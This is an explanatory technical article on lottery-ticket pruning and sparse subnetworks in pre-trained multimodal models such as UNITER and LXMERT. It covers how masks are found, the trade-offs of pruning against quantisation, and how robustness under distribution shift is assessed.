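# Sparse Subnetworks in Pre-trained Multimodal Models and Their Robustness to Distribution Shift

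## What are sparse subnetworks, winning tickets and distribution shifts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. Models that handle images and text together are usually trained twice. Pre-training uses a large, general collection of images paired with sentences. Fine-tuning is much shorter and uses data for a specific task, such as answering questions about photographs. For example, Tan and Bansal (2019) pre-trained LXMERT on 9.18 million image-and-sentence pairs, which took ten days on four graphics cards. Fine-tuning it then took only four passes over a task's own data.

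A sparse subnetwork is what remains of a model after pruning, which sets a share of its weights to zero. A pruned model needs less storage and, on the right hardware, less computation, and it often loses almost no accuracy on a standard test. But a standard test resembles the training data, so good accuracy on it doesn't show that the pruned model still works on inputs that look different.

### Masks and sparsity

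Let θ be the list of all the model's weights and f(x; θ) its output on an input x. A mask m is a list with a zero or a one for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The subnetwork is f(x; m ⊙ θ), the same function with each weight set to zero where the mask has a zero. Sparsity is the share of zeros in m, or 1 − ‖m‖₀/|θ|, where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in m and |θ| is the total number of weights.

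Here is a made-up network with six weights:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights θ₀ | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Trained weights θ | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pruned, m ⊙ θ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Pruned and reset, m ⊙ θ₀ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

The mask comes from the simplest pruning rule, which removes the weights closest to zero after training. Here it removes three of the six weights, so sparsity is 50%. The sixth weight is removed even though it started out as the largest, because the rule is based only on the weights' values after training. Retraining the subnetwork changes only the three remaining weights, while the pruned ones stay at zero. The lottery ticket hypothesis is about the last row, where the remaining weights return to their starting values.

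### The lottery ticket hypothesis

By 2018, pruning trained networks was an established technique, but the resulting sparse architectures learned more slowly and ended up less accurate when trained from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that the starting weights were the problem. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, when trained on its own from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps.

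Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (its error on held-out data) at step j, with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m for which j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|. A subnetwork that meets all three conditions is a winning ticket.

The evidence came from a simple loop: train the network, remove the smallest weights, put the survivors back to their starting values, train again, repeat. On a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, the subnetwork at 79% sparsity reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Test accuracy rose slightly with pruning and came back down to the original level only at about 96% sparsity. (Frankle and Carbin print the share of weights kept, so 21% in their graphs is 79% sparsity.)

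As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but gave the surviving weights new random starting values. At 79% sparsity, the original ticket learned 2.51 times faster than these redrawn copies and was half a percentage point more accurate. So the mask alone doesn't explain the result, at least on this network. The results were more mixed on small convolutional networks for colour photographs. Two of the three redrawn networks kept or slightly improved their accuracy at moderate sparsity, which suggests that the structure alone provides some of the benefit.

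A stranger version of the claim is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, without any training, performs about as well as a given trained network. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects proofs of this. The first proof required a random network far larger than the target network, and later ones reduced the excess to a logarithmic factor. These proofs guarantee that a good mask exists, but not that deleting small weights will find it.

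### Rewinding

The original method worked poorly on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) applied it to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. After a reset to the starting weights, the subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% from random pruning.

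Their remedy was rewinding. They trained the full network for k steps, saved its weights as θₖ, finished training, and pruned the network. They then reset the remaining weights to θₖ instead of θ₀. For ResNet-50, rewinding to about the fifth of 90 passes over the data was enough.

A little early training may matter so much because it makes the network stable to the order of its training data. Frankle and colleagues took a network at step k, trained two copies of it on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error of the mixtures αW₁ + (1−α)W₂ of the two sets of final weights, with α between 0 and 1. They call the network stable if the error rises by less than two percentage points along that line, meaning that the order of the data no longer determines which solution the network reaches. At the highest sparsities they tried, subnetworks matched the full network only when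 they were stable. This is a correlation over a handful of image classifiers, but stability distinguished the subnetworks that matched the full network from those that didn't very well.

After rewinding, the remaining weights no longer hold their random initial values, so Frankle and colleagues call such subnetworks "matching" instead of "winning tickets".

Maene, Li and Moens (2021) later showed in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* that large networks can be reset all the way to their starting weights after all, provided the training method is stable from the beginning. Their explanation is that tickets seem to retrain to the same regions that the dense network had already found, which would mean that the ticket could not be found without training the dense network first. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to train small networks from the start, but it matters much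 less to someone who already has a large pre-trained model and wants a smaller one.

The other result is from *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020), which retrained the surviving weights from their final values and rewound only the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size at each point in training. This matched or beat rewinding the weights in every setting tested, and it produced a ResNet-50 with about 83% sparsity and no loss of accuracy. Rewinding to early weights is therefore not necessary for a good pruned network, though it may still help us understand training.

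### When the starting weights are pre-trained

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) used the same procedure but set θ₀ to the pre-trained weights of BERT, a text model with 110 million parameters, instead of random numbers. The paper calls a subnetwork matching if, after fine-tuning on a task, it scores at least as well as the full model fine-tuned in the same way. A matching subnetwork is a winning ticket if its remaining weights start fine-tuning from their values in θ₀.

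They found winning tickets on every task they tried, at sparsities from 40% to 90%. They didn't need rewinding, which brought no notable gain. This fits the earlier results, because if a network needs some dense training before it can be pruned successfully, a pre-trained network has already had it.

The gaps between the ticket and the controls were much larger than on the digit network. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the full model scored 82.4 and the ticket at 70% sparsity scored 82.6. A random mask over the pre-trained weights scored 67.5. The ticket's mask scored 61.0 over random weights and 70.1 over pre-trained weights shuffled within each layer. The lottery metaphor fits rather badly here, because θ₀ now holds whatever the model learned in pre-training, and the mask picks out a part of it that is sufficient for the task.

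The BERT study accepted a subnetwork if its score was within one standard deviation of the full model's. For models of images and text, *Playing Lottery Tickets with Vision and Language* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) added the "relaxed" winning ticket, which has to reach only a stated share of the full model's score, usually 99%. The full model in that paper scored 70.64 on a set of questions about photographs, so a relaxed ticket needed at least 69.93. An average drop of less than a point can still include a large loss on a small group of questions, and shifted test sets often consist of such a group.

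### Four ways of joining images to text

Most of these models are built from transformers, networks that take in a list of vectors (tokens) and mix information between them layer by layer. The models differ in where they combine image and text information.

LXMERT is a two-stream model. An object detector finds 36 objects in the image and turns each into a vector. A five-layer transformer then processes the objects, a nine-layer one processes the words, and five more layers exchange information between the two.

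*UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced a single-stream model, which also starts from a detector's output but feeds image regions and words into one transformer as a single sequence. *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) kept the single stream but removed the detector. Its model cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each into a token with one matrix multiplication. This step uses 2.4 million weights, compared with 25 million for even a small ResNet, the type of network usually used for it.

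Gan and colleagues did not prune the detector when they pruned UNITER and LXMERT, so their "70% sparsity" refers only to the transformer's weights and excludes the detector, which also has to run.

CLIP belongs to a different family of models, with two separate encoders whose outputs are combined only at the end. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with their captions. Given a batch of N pairs, the model learns to identify the real pairs among the N × N possible combinations by making the vectors of true pairs similar and those of false pairs dissimilar. To classify a photograph, one encodes the class names as text and picks the one whose vector is nearest to the photograph's. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.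 Combining the outputs so late has a drawback, though. When Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's outputs for NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images, it reached 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The newest of the four designs attaches an image encoder to a large language model. LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), passes the image through CLIP's encoder, multiplies the result by a projection matrix, and feeds it to the language model Vicuna as if it were a sequence of words. Accounts differ on how much of the language model changes during training. The tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describe a first stage that updates only the projection and a second that updates both the projection and the language model. In *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), most of the language model stays frozen. Anyone comparing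 a pruned LLaVA-type model with its dense version should check which training procedure was used.

In these designs, pruning is easily confused with dropping image tokens. Pruning removes weights once, for every input, while dropping tokens shortens the list of vectors that the model processes for one image and leaves every weight in place. For example, a large image in ViLT gives 12 × 20 = 240 squares, and Kim and colleagues sampled at most 200 of them during pre-training. This reduced computation but left the model's sparsity at zero.

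### Kinds of distribution shift

Renda and colleagues define accuracy as performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. "Matching" and "winning ticket" normally refer to performance on that distribution too, so a subnetwork can meet either definition and still fail on test data from a different one. The test distribution can differ from the training distribution in several ways.

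The frequency of answers may change between training and testing. Suppose nine in ten training questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow", but most bananas in the test set are green. A model that guesses from the wording, without using the image, will do well in training and badly on the test. This reliance on wording is called answer bias, and it can produce many correct answers. Tan and Bansal list a language-only baseline that gets 44.3% on VQA, the standard benchmark of questions about photographs, where LXMERT gets 72.5%. On VQA's yes/no questions, the baseline gets 66.8%. On NLVR2, the same kind of baseline gets 51.1%, which is close to chance.

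The images may change in style or source, for example from photographs to sketches, or to pictures from another country or camera. Nobody designed these changes, and many things vary at once, so it is hard to tell which of them lowered a model's performance. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP, used without fine-tuning, is much more robust than ImageNet-trained classifiers of equal accuracy. Researchers use the term "effective robustness" for robustness beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

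In synthetic corruption, a program creates a distribution shift by adding noise or blur to the test images at a chosen strength. Researchers can then compare clean and corrupted versions of the same image. This gives them more control over the shift, but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

Models can also rely on spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in training but have no real connection to it. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may learn to detect grass instead of cows, and then fail on an image of a cow on a beach. This category overlaps with answer bias, which is itself a spurious cue in the text, and changing the answer frequencies is one way to make that cue unreliable.

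In all of these cases the question still has a right answer, and researchers measure how often the model gives it. Out-of-distribution detection is the separate problem of recognizing when an input is unfamiliar. A classifier of cats and dogs should label a sketch of a cat as a cat, but it should report low confidence on a photograph of a tractor because neither label is correct. Pruning could affect these two abilities separately. For example, a subnetwork might label sketches as accurately as before pruning but now report as much confidence on tractors as on cats.

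### Why moving a mask to a new task is not a test of robustness

Lottery ticket papers often report that a mask "transfers", and it is tempting to hear this as a claim about generalisation. It helps to write down what happens to the weights. Let A be the data that produced the mask, and B some other data:

| Question | Mask from | Weights trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | A | A | A |
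| Transfer of a mask, with retraining | A | B | B |
| Accuracy under shift, without retraining | A | A | B |

Chen and colleagues studied the question in the middle row using BERT. They found a mask on one task, reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values, added a new output layer, and then trained and tested the network on a second task. At 70% sparsity, a mask found on BERT's pre-training task, predicting hidden words, did at least as well on every other task as the mask found on that task. This is a strong result about reusing masks, and it is useful because finding a mask takes more computation than training the full model. But the weights had been trained on data from the second task before the test, so the test was in-distribution for them. Gan and colleagues used the same procedure for images and text.

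A subnetwork whose mask came from data with yellow bananas will learn to answer "green" if it is retrained on data where bananas are green. This shows that the mask left enough capacity to learn the new answer. Without retraining, the model may well keep answering "yellow".

Gan and colleagues follow UNITER in using "in-domain and out-of-domain" to describe pre-training datasets, not shifted test sets. The in-domain datasets are the two on which most of the benchmark tasks are built, and the out-of-domain datasets are additional captioned images from the web.

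## How is a subnetwork found in a pre-trained model?

Each method below produces a mask. Magnitude pruning chooses the mask using only the weights, while the other methods also use data. To compare them, we will use each method to remove four of the eight weights in a made-up layer with four inputs and two outputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, pre-trained | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
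| Output 2, pre-trained | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Output 1, fine-tuned | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Output 2, fine-tuned | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.05 |

### One-shot magnitude pruning

This method sorts the weights by absolute value and removes the smallest ones in a single step. For a target sparsity s, let τ be the cutoff such that a fraction s of the values |Wᵢⱼ| are no larger than τ. Then mᵢⱼ = 1 if |Wᵢⱼ| > τ, and 0 otherwise.

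In the fine-tuned layer, 50% sparsity puts τ at 0.3, so −0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 go. The mask is [1 1 1 0] for output 1 and [0 0 1 0] for output 2. (The pre-trained weights happen to give the same mask here.)

One-shot pruning takes very little compute and can work well. On Frankle and Carbin's digit network, one-shot tickets learned faster than the full network at sparsities from about 33% to 82%. However, the method scores all the weights before removing any, so if two small weights do nearly the same job, it may remove both even though the network needs one of them.

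Chen and colleagues used repeated pruning to find a BERT mask that they could reuse on every task at 70% sparsity. A mask taken from the pre-trained weights in one step matched the task's own mask on only four of eleven tasks.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Iterative pruning uses Frankle and Carbin's loop of training, pruning and resetting, but starts from the pre-trained weights and resets to them after each round.

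Suppose each round removes two weights from the example layer. Round one removes −0.05 and 0.1, and the other six weights return to their pre-trained values. The second fine-tuning runs without the two removed weights, so it may end at different values, say [0.9, −0.5, 0.25, 0] and [−0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0]. Round two removes 0.2 and 0.25. The final mask is [1 1 0 0] and [1 0 1 0], and the ticket's weights are 0.8, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.5. One-shot pruning removed the first weight of output 2, but here it is kept because its magnitude grew after its neighbour was removed.

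The reset isn't clearly needed for accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried pruning BERT without it, continuing to train from the current weights instead. The results were up to two points better on some tasks and up to three points worse on others.

The main drawback is training time. When Gan and colleagues pruned UNITER on its pre-training tasks, each round took 10% of the original number of training steps, so their nine rounds together took about as long as pre-training UNITER from scratch.

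### Does "10% per round" mean 61% or 90%?

If each round removes a share p of the weights that remain, then sparsity after k rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula given in *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019). Removing 10% of the original number of weights each time gives a very different schedule:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
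| 10% of the remaining weights | 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% | 41% | 47% | 52% | 57% | 61% |
| 10% of the original weights | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets* (2021) is a clear example of the upper row. It removed 10% of the remaining weights in each of 35 rounds, leaving about 3% of the original weights, as the formula predicts.

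Gan and colleagues' paper is inconsistent on this point. Their pseudocode removes 10% of the non-zero weights per round, as in the upper row. But they pruned for nine rounds on the pre-training tasks and report results for those masks at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% sparsity, with curves that continue to 90%. At the upper row's rate, nine rounds would reach only 61% sparsity. Reaching 80% would take 16 rounds, and 90% would take 22. The lower row fits both the nine rounds and the reported sparsities, which are multiples of 10%.

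The earlier BERT paper has the same mismatch. Its pseudocode removes 10% of the remaining weights each round, but its results are at 40%, 50% and so on up to 90% sparsity. Chen and colleagues published an example command with their code for the sentence-pair task MNLI, which trains for 30 passes over the data and saves the model every three. If each save marks one round, that makes ten rounds, which would reach only 65% on the upper row, yet the paper reports an MNLI ticket at 70%. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) includes a later reimplementation that raises sparsity by ten percentage points at a time, and it cites Chen and colleagues for that schedule.

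So the pseudocode cannot describe the nine pre-training rounds, and steps of ten percentage points are the most likely explanation. This is less certain for pruning on individual tasks, because Gan and colleagues don't give the number of rounds there. The labels may also reflect the number of rounds rather than the percentage of weights set to zero, in which case a "70%" ticket would have 52% sparsity. Nothing else suggests this, but neither paper reports the number of zeros, and counting them in a saved mask would resolve the question.

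If sparsity rises in steps of ten percentage points, the step from 80% to 90% removes half of the remaining weights at once. Some of the damage at very high sparsity could therefore come from the pruning schedule rather than from the sparsity itself.

### Mask training

Mask training keeps the weights fixed and learns the mask by gradient descent. Each weight gets a real-valued score rᵢⱼ, and the mask keeps the weights whose scores reach a threshold φ:

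mᵢⱼ = 1 if rᵢⱼ ≥ φ, and 0 otherwise.

The model runs with m ⊙ W in place of W, and its errors on the training data give a loss L. The difficulty is that a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the true gradient for the score is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient for the mask entry and applies it to the score as if the threshold weren't there:

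rᵢⱼ ← rᵢⱼ − η ∂L/∂mᵢⱼ, where η is the learning rate.

By the chain rule, ∂L/∂mᵢⱼ is the weight Wᵢⱼ times the loss gradient with respect to the product mᵢⱼWᵢⱼ. This is generally nonzero even when mᵢⱼ = 0, so learning the mask can restore a removed weight, whereas iterative magnitude pruning removes weights permanently.

The scores need starting values. Liu and colleagues run one-shot magnitude pruning first, then give a score of αφ to each weight it keeps and zero to each weight it removes, with φ = 0.01 and α = 2. In the example layer, four weights therefore start at 0.02 and four at 0. Here is one update with η = 0.01 and invented gradients:

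| Weight | Starting score | ∂L/∂m | New score | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, −0.5, 0.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | stays 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.008 | 1 becomes 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.015 | 0 becomes 1 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.008 | stays 0 |
| 0.1, −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays 0 |

The new mask is [1 1 0 0] and [0 1 1 0]. It keeps a weight of 0.2 and drops one of 0.4, which magnitude pruning would not do with these values.

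If the same gradients came up again, the score of −0.3 would rise to 0.016. That would put five scores above the threshold and lower sparsity to 37.5%. To prevent this, the method recomputes the threshold φ during training. In this example, any threshold above 0.016 and no higher than 0.02 would restore sparsity to 50%.

Liu and colleagues noticed that BERT subnetworks with a lower pre-training loss right after pruning also tended to do better after fine-tuning. They therefore trained masks to lower that loss directly, using Wikipedia text. The objective was either to predict hidden words or to reproduce the full model's internal vectors. After fine-tuning, these subnetworks did better overall than those from one-shot or iterative magnitude pruning, and the search took far fewer training steps than the iterative method.

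Si, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure to LXMERT in *Compressing and Debiasing Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models for Visual Question Answering*. They found that starting from weight magnitudes works better than starting from random scores, as others had found for text models.

Mask training is useful for studying robustness because the remaining weights keep their values, so any change in accuracy under shift comes only from removing the others. Researchers can also choose the loss freely, so Si and colleagues could use one that penalises answer bias.

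### Pruning a finished model without retraining

Repeated fine-tuning is practical for BERT or LXMERT but much less so for a model with billions of weights. Post-training pruning uses only a small calibration sample, a set of inputs run through the model to see what each layer receives.

Weight magnitude alone is a poor guide to which weights to remove from a very large model. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, kept its accuracy under magnitude pruning only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. A likely reason is that a few input features in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can affect the output more than a large weight on another feature.

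Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Wanda that takes this into account:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over the calibration sample. Wanda compares the scores separately for each output and removes the same share of weights from each. If the four inputs of the example layer have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 10, the scores are [0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 1.0] for output 1 and [0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5] for output 2, so the mask rows are [1 0 0 1] and [0 0 1 1]. Wanda keeps the smallest weight in the layer, −0.05, because its input is large.

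SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights. It looks for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to the original, by minimising ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖². With H = XXᵀ, which records how strongly the inputs vary together, removing weight wₘ costs an error εₘ and calls for a correction δₘ to the other weights in its row:

εₘ = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

δₘ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · H⁻¹₍:,ₘ₎

Here H⁻¹₍:,ₘ₎ is column m of the inverse. Suppose inputs 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.8 and the other inputs are uncorrelated. Removing the weight 0.4 on input 3 of output 1 adds 0.058 to the squared error, instead of the 0.16 it would add without the correlation. The increase is smaller because input 4 can partly replace input 3, and the correction raises input 4's weight from 0.1 to 0.42.

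If the inputs are all uncorrelated, εₘ is the square of Wanda's score, as Sun and colleagues show, so the two scores rank the weights in a row in the same order.

An exact solution would need a separate matrix inverse for every row, because each row has its own mask. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by processing the columns from left to right and correcting only the weights to the right of each weight they remove. All rows can then share the same sequence of inverses. This let them prune OPT-175B on one graphics card in under 4.5 hours. The order of the columns is arbitrary, and *ROSE* (2026) changes it to try to improve accuracy.

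Sun and colleagues compared the methods on the LLaMA language models, using the same 128 text sequences for calibration. The numbers are average accuracy in per cent over seven tasks, with no retraining:

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 59.99 | 67.08 |
| Magnitude, 50% sparsity | 46.94 | 60.93 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 54.94 | 67.28 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 54.21 | 67.03 |

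Wanda does about as well as SparseGPT even though it doesn't adjust the surviving weights, and its scores can be 300 times faster to compute. Because those weights are unchanged, Wanda's result is a subnetwork in the strict sense, m ⊙ θ, whereas SparseGPT changes them slightly. At 50% sparsity, the larger model loses almost nothing, but the 7B model loses more than five points with either method.

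Both methods depend on the calibration sample. If input 4 had been small in the sample, Wanda would have removed the weight −0.05. A mask chosen using one kind of input may therefore work less well on another, which is a concern under distribution shift.

### Uniform and global sparsity

A sparsity of 70% can be distributed across a model's layers in different ways. Uniform allocation removes 70% of the weights in every matrix. Global allocation ranks all the model's weights together and removes the lowest-ranked 70%, so some layers may lose far more than others.

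Suppose that a second layer also has eight weights, all smaller than 0.05 in absolute value. Global magnitude pruning at 50% would delete that entire layer and leave the example layer untouched, whereas uniform pruning would remove four weights from each. Global ranking makes sense when magnitudes are comparable across layers, but otherwise it can delete a layer that the model needs.

Chen and colleagues rank weights across the whole model, as do Gan and colleagues. Liu and colleagues rank them within each matrix, Si and colleagues do so by default, and SparseGPT and Wanda also give every layer the same sparsity. These differences make it harder to compare results across papers, even at the same overall sparsity. Si and colleagues also test different sparsities for the language, image and cross-modal parts of LXMERT, which raises the separate question of which parts tolerate pruning.

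Wanda's grouping is stricter still, because it removes the same share of each output's weights. Sun and colleagues found that this consistently worked better in language models than ranking weights across a whole layer, even with plain magnitudes as the score. They did not see the same benefit in image classifiers. A model that joins an image encoder to a language model contains both kinds of network, so neither finding is enough to choose a grouping for it.

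### What sparsity saves

A pruned model must store the surviving weights and their positions. The simplest way to record the positions is a mask with one bit per original weight. With 16-bit weights and sparsity s, the total storage per original weight is 16(1 − s) + 1 bits, which is 9 bits at 50% sparsity and 5.8 bits at 70%.

Quantisation to 4 bits keeps every weight and stores each one in about 4 bits, plus a little for scaling factors. Pruning 16-bit weights without quantising them takes less storage than this only above 81% sparsity, but UNITER's relaxed tickets exist at 50% to 70%. So pruning is usually the worse choice if the only goal is to save storage.

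Pruning can be combined with storing weights in fewer bits. Frantar and Alistarh removed half of OPT-175B's weights and stored the rest in 4 bits each, with a negligible loss in the model's ability to predict text. Recording whether each weight was kept takes one more bit, so the average is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits per original weight. The model takes about 320 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it would shrink to roughly 60 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics card.

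Speed is harder to gain. A graphics card multiplies matrices in regular dense blocks, and a zero in such a block takes as long to multiply as any other number. Software can skip the zeros, but it has to look up where the other weights are and fetch scattered data, which often takes more time than it saves. However, Chen and colleagues point to one library that runs networks with 70% to 90% scattered zeros significantly faster on smartphones. They did not measure speed-ups for their own tickets, and Gan and colleagues also left that to future work.

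To suit the hardware, the 2:4 pattern requires two of every four consecutive weights in a row to be zero. Each group then keeps the same number of weights, and recent NVIDIA cards have circuits that skip the zeros. The one-shot mask [1 1 1 0] and [0 0 1 0] breaks this rule because it keeps three weights in the first group and one in the second. To comply, magnitude pruning has to drop 0.4 from the first group and keep −0.3 in the second. The pattern allows only 36 of the 70 ways to keep four of the eight weights.

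Requiring the zeros to follow the 2:4 pattern lowers accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' tests of Wanda at 50% sparsity, accuracy fell from 54.21 to 48.53 on LLaMA 7B and from 67.03 to 64.14 on LLaMA-2 70B. The pattern also fixes sparsity at 50%, so the hardware provides no additional benefit for a subnetwork with 70% sparsity. *SpenseGPT* (2026) tries to ease this trade-off by combining sparse and dense multiplication within a layer.

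Removing whole neurons, attention heads or layers avoids the problem because it leaves a smaller dense model. But such structured pruning usually damages accuracy at much lower sparsity.

### Are lottery tickets useful in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that the lottery ticket approach "has not materialized as a practical method". The standard search still requires training the large network first, and years of work on finding tickets before training have made limited progress. They also doubt that the sparsity could make training much faster on modern hardware.

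Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, said in a 2023 interview on The Gradient Podcast, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". He added that the original paper still had lessons for how to do science and which science to do.

Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that second point. They think lottery tickets remain a good setting for testing general ideas about why networks can lose so many weights, and they credit lottery ticket research with influencing later work on quantisation and on fine-tuning only a few weights. In 2020, Chen and colleagues similarly described their BERT experiments as a scientific study rather than an attempt to gain speed on a particular platform.

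Searching for a subnetwork in a pre-trained model takes compute beyond the dense training already done. A search that takes as long as pre-training is worthwhile only if the subnetwork is reused many times, and 4-bit quantisation is an alternative that takes little compute. Iterative pruning of scattered weights therefore looks hard to justify today as a way to make models smaller or faster.

A subnetwork can be scientifically informative even if it would make a poor product. If it keeps 99% of the full model's accuracy on ordinary questions but fails on shifted ones, that is good evidence that the weights sufficient for ordinary questions are not sufficient for shifted ones.

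## Do vision-language models contain winning tickets?

In the BERT experiments of Chen and colleagues, which set the pattern for later work on images and text, winning tickets ranged in sparsity from 40% on SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) to 90% on QQP (spotting duplicate questions). Sparsity did not seem to depend on any property of the task, such as the amount of training data. The 90% ticket on WNLI, a small test of what pronouns refer to, is less impressive than it sounds, because the full model scored only 54.9 and a random mask scored 53.5.

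Gan and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on UNITER. For each of seven tasks, they found a mask by iterative magnitude pruning and retrained the subnetwork on the same task from its pre-trained weights. Under the strict definition, which requires a subnetwork to match the full model, they found winning tickets only on NLVR2 and image-text retrieval, at 40% sparsity. They therefore introduced the 99% standard, under which they report tickets on every task at 50% to 70% sparsity.

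### UNITER's scores on seven tasks

In VQA and GQA, the model answers questions about photographs. In VCR (visual commonsense reasoning), it answers questions about what is going on in a scene and picks a reason for its answer. In SNLI-VE it judges whether an image supports a sentence, and in RefCOCO+ it picks the region of an image that a phrase describes. Flickr30k tests retrieval in both directions, so seven tasks give eight scores:

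| | Sparsity | Dense | 99% of dense | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, BERT weights | Ticket's mask, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 70% | 70.64 | 69.93 | 69.98 | 60.45 | 67.98 | 60.46 |
| GQA | 70% | 59.64 | 59.04 | 59.26 | 55.95 | 58.45 | 47.49 |
| VCR | 50% | 54.37 | 53.83 | 53.15 | 25.35 | 50.39 | 6.25 |
| NLVR2 | 60% | 76.75 | 75.98 | 76.32 | 52.42 | 54.15 | 51.52 |
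| SNLI-VE | 60% | 78.47 | 77.69 | 77.69 | 71.30 | 76.45 | 69.32 |
| RefCOCO+ | 70% | 74.73 | 73.98 | 74.06 | 72.95 | 71.09 | 67.34 |
| Flickr30k, find the image | 60% | 71.25 | 70.54 | 70.15 | 61.44 | 63.38 | 38.94 |
| Flickr30k, find the caption | 60% | 84.63 | 83.78 | 83.77 | 76.80 | 79.30 | 48.00 |

Three of the eight tickets have average scores just below the threshold of 99% of the dense score. Caption retrieval misses it by 0.01, image retrieval by 0.39 and VCR by 0.68. Each shortfall is smaller than the standard deviation over three runs, so these tickets may or may not meet the threshold. VCR is weakest, at 97.8% of the dense score even though half the weights remain. Gan and colleagues also chose the sparsity for each task using the same scores they report, which slightly favours the tickets.

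The BERT and UNITER studies used different standards for winning tickets, so part of the difference between BERT's true tickets and UNITER's approximate ones comes from how noisy the benchmarks are. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT's ticket scored 53.8 and the full model 54.5. The ticket's score is 98.7% of the full model's, which would fail the relaxed standard used for UNITER, but it counted as a winning ticket because CoLA scores vary by almost a point between runs. UNITER's VQA ticket reached 99.1% of the full model's score but fails the BERT standard, because VQA scores vary by less than a tenth of a point.

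VCR tolerates little pruning. Gan and colleagues suggest that this is because commonsense knowledge is harder to learn and small weights are essential to it, but they did not test this explanation. Their set-up may also have contributed. For simplicity, they left out the second stage of pre-training that UNITER normally goes through before VCR, so the model had more to learn during fine-tuning and may have needed more of its weights.

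### What the mask and the starting weights each contribute

The last three columns of the table show controls that test whether a ticket needs its particular mask and its pre-trained values. The random mask keeps UNITER's pre-trained values but changes which weights survive pruning. The other two controls keep the ticket's mask but change the starting values for retraining. Gan and colleagues report no spread for these controls, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

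The choice of mask usually matters a great deal. With a random mask, the VQA score is 9.5 points lower than the ticket's, the VCR score falls by more than half, and the NLVR2 score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RefCOCO+, however, a network with 70% of its weights removed at random still scores 72.95, only 1.1 points below the ticket, so the ticket's high score is weak evidence that iterative pruning found the right weights.

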